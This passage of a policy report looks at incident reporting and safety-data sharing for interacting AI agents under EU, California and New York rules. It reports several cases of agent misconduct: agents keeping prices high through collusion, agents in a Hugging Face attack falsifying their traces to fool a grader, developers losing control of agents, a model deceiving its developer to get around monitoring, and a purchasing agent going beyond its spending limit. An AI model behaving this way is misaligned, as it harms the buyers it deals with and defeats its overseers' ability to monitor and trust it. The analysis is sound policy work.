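- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The Forum's public description doesn't list group behaviour as a category, but some findings about groups would fit the existing categories. A way to make agents pass a jailbreak to each other is a vulnerability, and a group's ability to carry out a cyberattack that one agent can't is a capability of concern.

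Price agreements between agents, poor coordination and overloaded queues fit the three existing categories less well, since they can occur without an attacker, a broken safeguard or a dangerous ability. Members could add a fourth category for harmful interactions between different companies' agents. A report might give the mix of agents, the scenario and the failure rate, without instructions or full traces. This would still exclude developers that aren't members, even though their agents may interact with members' agents.

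### Aviation and cybersecurity

Aviation shows what can happen when companies don't share. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which started in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator has agreed not to use the reports to punish people, except when they involve crimes or accidents. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

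The features of aviation incident reporting that would be useful for AI are a trusted recipient, limited protection from punishment, and a separate process for serious accidents. Anonymity would be harder to preserve. Many airlines may fly the same kind of aircraft, but a report about two agents bargaining in an unusual way could easily identify both developers. Pilots often gain personal protection by reporting, whereas an AI company may be disclosing a fault in its own product. Lessons about AI models may also become outdated sooner, because a model may be replaced within months, while a lesson about flying near a particular mountain stays useful for decades.

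Cybersecurity law provides a closer model. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a computer used in an attack. Companies that follow its rules, including removing irrelevant personal information, are protected from lawsuits over the sharing. The law also exempts these exchanges between companies from antitrust law, but does not permit price-fixing or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. A proposal published in Lawfare would use this exemption as a model for AI safety.

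The protection has been unreliable. The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. A company would have to check that the law was in force before relying on it, so it is a poor basis for an exchange meant to last several years.

Legal protection does not guarantee that anyone will share. The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the number of cyber threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped taking part.

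Companies also have different incentives when sharing cyber threat data than when sharing AI test results. Companies that share the address of an attacker's computer have a common enemy and usually reveal little about their own products. A report that two agents kept prices high reveals a fault in the companies' products, and it probably isn't a cyber threat indicator. An AI law based on the 2015 Act would need its own definition of what companies may share.

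### Justified secrecy and disguised collusion

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Traces of model interactions may contain customers' data, and publishing a weakness before it is fixed can cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. If every developer adopts the same tests, they will all miss the same problems. It may be better for developers to share the failures they find while keeping some of their methods separate.

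Talks about safety can also give competitors an opportunity to collude. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

Technical cooperation between competitors can break competition law. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. The companies held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. They had the technology to clean it more thoroughly than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so.

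If AI developers shared test results and each learned that its rivals' agents broke rules in 5% of runs, they might all settle on 5% as good enough, and none would have to spend more on safety. An exchange is safer if an outside body runs it, keeps prices and release plans out, and records what the companies discuss. Each company should then decide separately whether to delay or change its model. Publishing the failure rates would also let customers choose the safer product, giving companies a reason to do better than their rivals.

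## What must regulators be told about interacting models, and by whom?

Developers of the most advanced models must report certain serious incidents to regulators in the EU and California, and from January 2027 in New York too. These rules can cover harm done by a group of agents if it is severe enough. But if two companies' agents settle on a bad price and neither model malfunctions, probably nobody has to report it.

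### The rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents.

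A voluntary code of practice describes the Act's requirements in more detail. Regulators assume that a provider who follows the code is complying with the Act, while other providers must show compliance in another way. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

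The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers incidents. A signatory must send a first report to the EU's AI Office within two days if its model led to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

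The code also lists "colluding" with other AI models, and miscoordination or conflict with them, among the tendencies that can create systemic risk. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) called the code the first governance framework to acknowledge such risks. But signatories only have to consider these tendencies when they assess a model. They don't have to file an incident report about collusion unless it leads to one of the serious harms.

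Developers might be able to avoid even the duty to assess collusion. Under the code, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Widespread price collusion could easily meet the last two conditions. But the pricing programs at German petrol stations weren't advanced AI, so a developer could argue that price collusion doesn't meet the first.

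California's rules are in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or State of California's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The act lists four kinds of incident:

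- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count).

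A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The final version is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

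| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
| Who receives reports | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
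| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk |
| Collusion or interaction with other models | A source of risk to assess, not a trigger | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The closest either state law comes to addressing interaction between models is an exception for harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

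Both states also require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, which they can do in a system card. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer can therefore comply without testing how its model behaves with other models.

### A price that nobody has to report

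Suppose a chain of clinics uses an AI agent to buy gloves, and a manufacturer uses another to sell them. The two agents run on models from different developers. The clinics have told their agent never to let stocks run out, and the manufacturer has told its agent to protect the profit margin. Every month, the agents find that the quickest way to close a deal is to add 2% to last month's price, although other suppliers still charge $10 a box.

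After 12 rises, the price is

$10 × 1.02¹² ≈ $12.68

If the clinics buy 10,000 boxes a month, they overpay by about $168,000 over the year. Neither agent has lied, disobeyed its instructions or broken its developer's rules.

Under the EU code, only the two developers could be required to report the overcharge, because the chapter applies to providers of models and not to companies that use them. The overcharge doesn't threaten infrastructure, cybersecurity or anyone's life. It might conceivably count as serious harm to property, but $168,000 over a year probably isn't serious enough. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, so a cautious developer might report it anyway.

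But the developers probably wouldn't know. The code requires them to tell users and other companies how to report an incident, so the clinics could alert a developer. Someone at the clinics would have to notice the incident first, though, and Anthropic's employees in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker model got them a worse price.

In California, the overcharge fits none of the four kinds of incident. About 6,000 pairs of agents like this one would together overcharge their buyers by $1 billion in a year, but through thousands of separate deals rather than a single incident. Bargaining badly is also not one of the acts the law lists. If the sales agent had lied about its costs, that might be theft by false pretence, but the loss would still be far below the threshold.

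The answer will be the same in New York, since the definitions are nearly identical. The 72-hour deadline matters only if there is something to report.

Competition law doesn't fill the gap either. A buyer and a seller are free to agree on a price, even a bad one. If several manufacturers' agents had kept their prices high together, that might have been illegal, but competition law mainly prohibits such conduct and doesn't generally require companies to report it.

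| Party | What it can see | Why it might stay silent | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics | Their own agent's trace and the prices they paid | They may not notice | None |
| Manufacturer | Its own agent's trace and the prices it charged | It earns more | None |
| Each developer | At most, its own model's side of the deal | The model did nothing wrong | Probably none |
| Marketplace, if there is one | Prices across many buyers and sellers | It may earn a commission | Only what its own rules require |

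The laws work better when agents do something drastic. The attack on Hugging Face would fall under the EU code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks if the EU's rules applied to the models involved. California's law fits the attack less neatly. Unless the damage was enormous, the most relevant ground for reporting would be deception, because some agents falsified their own traces to fool a grader. Lawyers could still dispute whether this deceived the developer and whether it materially increased catastrophic risk.

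### Proposals for agents from different companies

The Australian government's August 2026 study helps identify who could have caught the glove problem. For agents that meet in a shared environment, Reid and colleagues divide the controls among the companies that deploy the agents, the agreement that binds those companies, and the infrastructure the agents use. The clinics could require a person to approve any price rise above 5% a year. The agreement could require every company to report incidents and share monitoring data. The marketplace could watch for prices that rise together and suspend the agents responsible.

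Reid and colleagues point out that price collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents do it, so they argue that the agreement must require monitoring. They also describe a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which a company can see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern that spans many companies. For example, the clinics might think that the price of gloves was rising everywhere, when a marketplace with a hundred buyers could see that it wasn't.

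A marketplace can also fix a problem without any regulator hearing of it. In one of the study's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 by mistake, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent had checked its limit only at the start of several days of bargaining, so it closes a deal it no longer has permission to make. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. That may be good enough for one server order, but a regulator would need the marketplace's records of such disputes to know how often this happens.

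The study makes no policy recommendations, and its framework is not binding. It is also less useful if the two agents meet on the open internet, where there is no marketplace operator to monitor them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's September memo with the Brookings Institution comes closer to an agenda for governments. It grew out of a workshop of 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), and proposes five actions. Each would help with the gloves:

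- **Identify:** Standard IDs for agents and registries of models would show which companies and models were behind the deal.
- **Evaluate:** Tests of purchasing and sales agents together might reveal the 2% habit before release.
- **Monitor:** Continuous monitoring could catch the rising price after a few months, and automated controls could pause the agents.
- **Report:** A reporting channel for early signs of trouble would let the clinics or the marketplace raise the alarm before the problem spread.
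- **Incentivise:** Liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards could give the manufacturer a reason to look for a problem that it profits from.

The reporting proposal depends heavily on the first three proposals. If nobody knows which models are involved or what a normal price would be, a report can include little more than the fact that gloves have become expensive.

### Why companies may hesitate to volunteer findings

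A company that volunteers a finding can't be sure what the government will do with it. In October 2026, the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Curi's source said each demand was over 50 pages and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Such demands help the government gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Later that month, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

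California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices and of deceiving the public. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

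In its suit against OpenAI, California alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state then used that figure in its case, which could worry other companies' lawyers. OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If so, a developer that has kept quiet about a similar number of incidents currently looks better than OpenAI does.

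But the suit also shows the legal risk of saying too little. California alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. Because the attorney general was already investigating, the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that came forward without being asked.

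### The case for compulsory disclosure

Compulsory reporting makes honesty less of a disadvantage. If every developer has to report the same kinds of failure, a long list of incidents no longer makes one company look unusually careless. Regulators can also compare companies more fairly, since voluntary reports may mostly reflect who chose to report.

Failures between two companies' agents are another reason for regulators to require reports. Each company has only its own record of what happened, and the company that benefits has little reason to share it. Requiring both companies to report would let a regulator combine their records. This would also help with disputes over blame, which New York's law leaves open because it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

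A duty doesn't guarantee compliance, though. Looking only at money, a company gains by reporting when

p × F > c

where p is the chance of getting caught if it stays silent, F is the fine and c is the cost of disclosure. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most $100,000, or 0.02% of the revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as a large developer ($500 million a year). For repeat violations the maximum is $3 million, which raises the expected fine to at most $300,000. Either amount could easily be less than the cost of bad publicity. Fear of a scandal if the silence came to light would probably matter more than the fine.

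Reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident under the EU code, and from when it discovers the incident in California, so a developer that doesn't look for collusion can avoid having to report it. New York's wording is somewhat stricter, because its deadline also starts when a developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A duty to report interactions would still need a duty to test or monitor for them. The EU code requires signatories to evaluate their models and monitor them after release, but it doesn't require tests with other companies' agents.

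A broad duty to report could overwhelm regulators with false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 deals between agents is seriously overpriced, and an automated monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of normal deals. Out of a million deals, it would flag 900 overpriced ones and 9,990 normal ones, so about 92% of the reports would be wrong. A more sensible rule would require a report only when a pattern continues for several months or appears again in a controlled test. Developers could report the results of group tests in a regular summary, much as California already requires large developers to summarise the risks of their internal use of models every three months.

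New York may be able to add such a requirement most easily. Its law lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that support safety and transparency, without waiting for the legislature. Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. Adding a new kind of incident there would probably require new legislation. The EU could revise its code, but the code must use the AI Act's definitions, which limits how broadly it can interpret "serious incident".

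### Confidential, public and protected reports

Confidential filing lets a developer give a regulator details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. But a confidential report can still lead to enforcement. California's emergency office and attorney general may pass reports to other parts of the government, and New York's office must consider sending them to its attorney general, who can sue developers that break the law. Confidential filing also doesn't warn other developers or the clinics unless the regulator shares what it learned.

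Public summaries reach more people but contain less information. California's emergency office must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year from January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from January 2028. The EU code requires signatories to publish summaries of their risk assessments where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information.

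Reports are hard to keep anonymous when there are so few developers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to only five to 15 providers. If the regulator removed every detail that could identify a provider, a summary might contain only the number of incidents that year, which wouldn't help anyone prevent another.

Protected reporting deals most directly with the fear of punishment. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but it does not promise that the report won't be used against the company. California's act protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but not the developer that employs them. Neither would have much effect on a developer deciding whether to reveal a pricing failure.

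Aviation's limited protection for pilots suggests a stronger version. If a company reports promptly, the regulator could agree not to use the report as evidence against it, but still act on evidence from other sources. The protection would have to exclude deliberate harm and concealment, or companies could report misconduct just to make it harder to punish. When a failure involves two companies, the regulator could also offer better terms to the first to report it, as competition authorities do with cartels. The manufacturer would then have a reason to report the rising price of gloves before the clinics noticed it.
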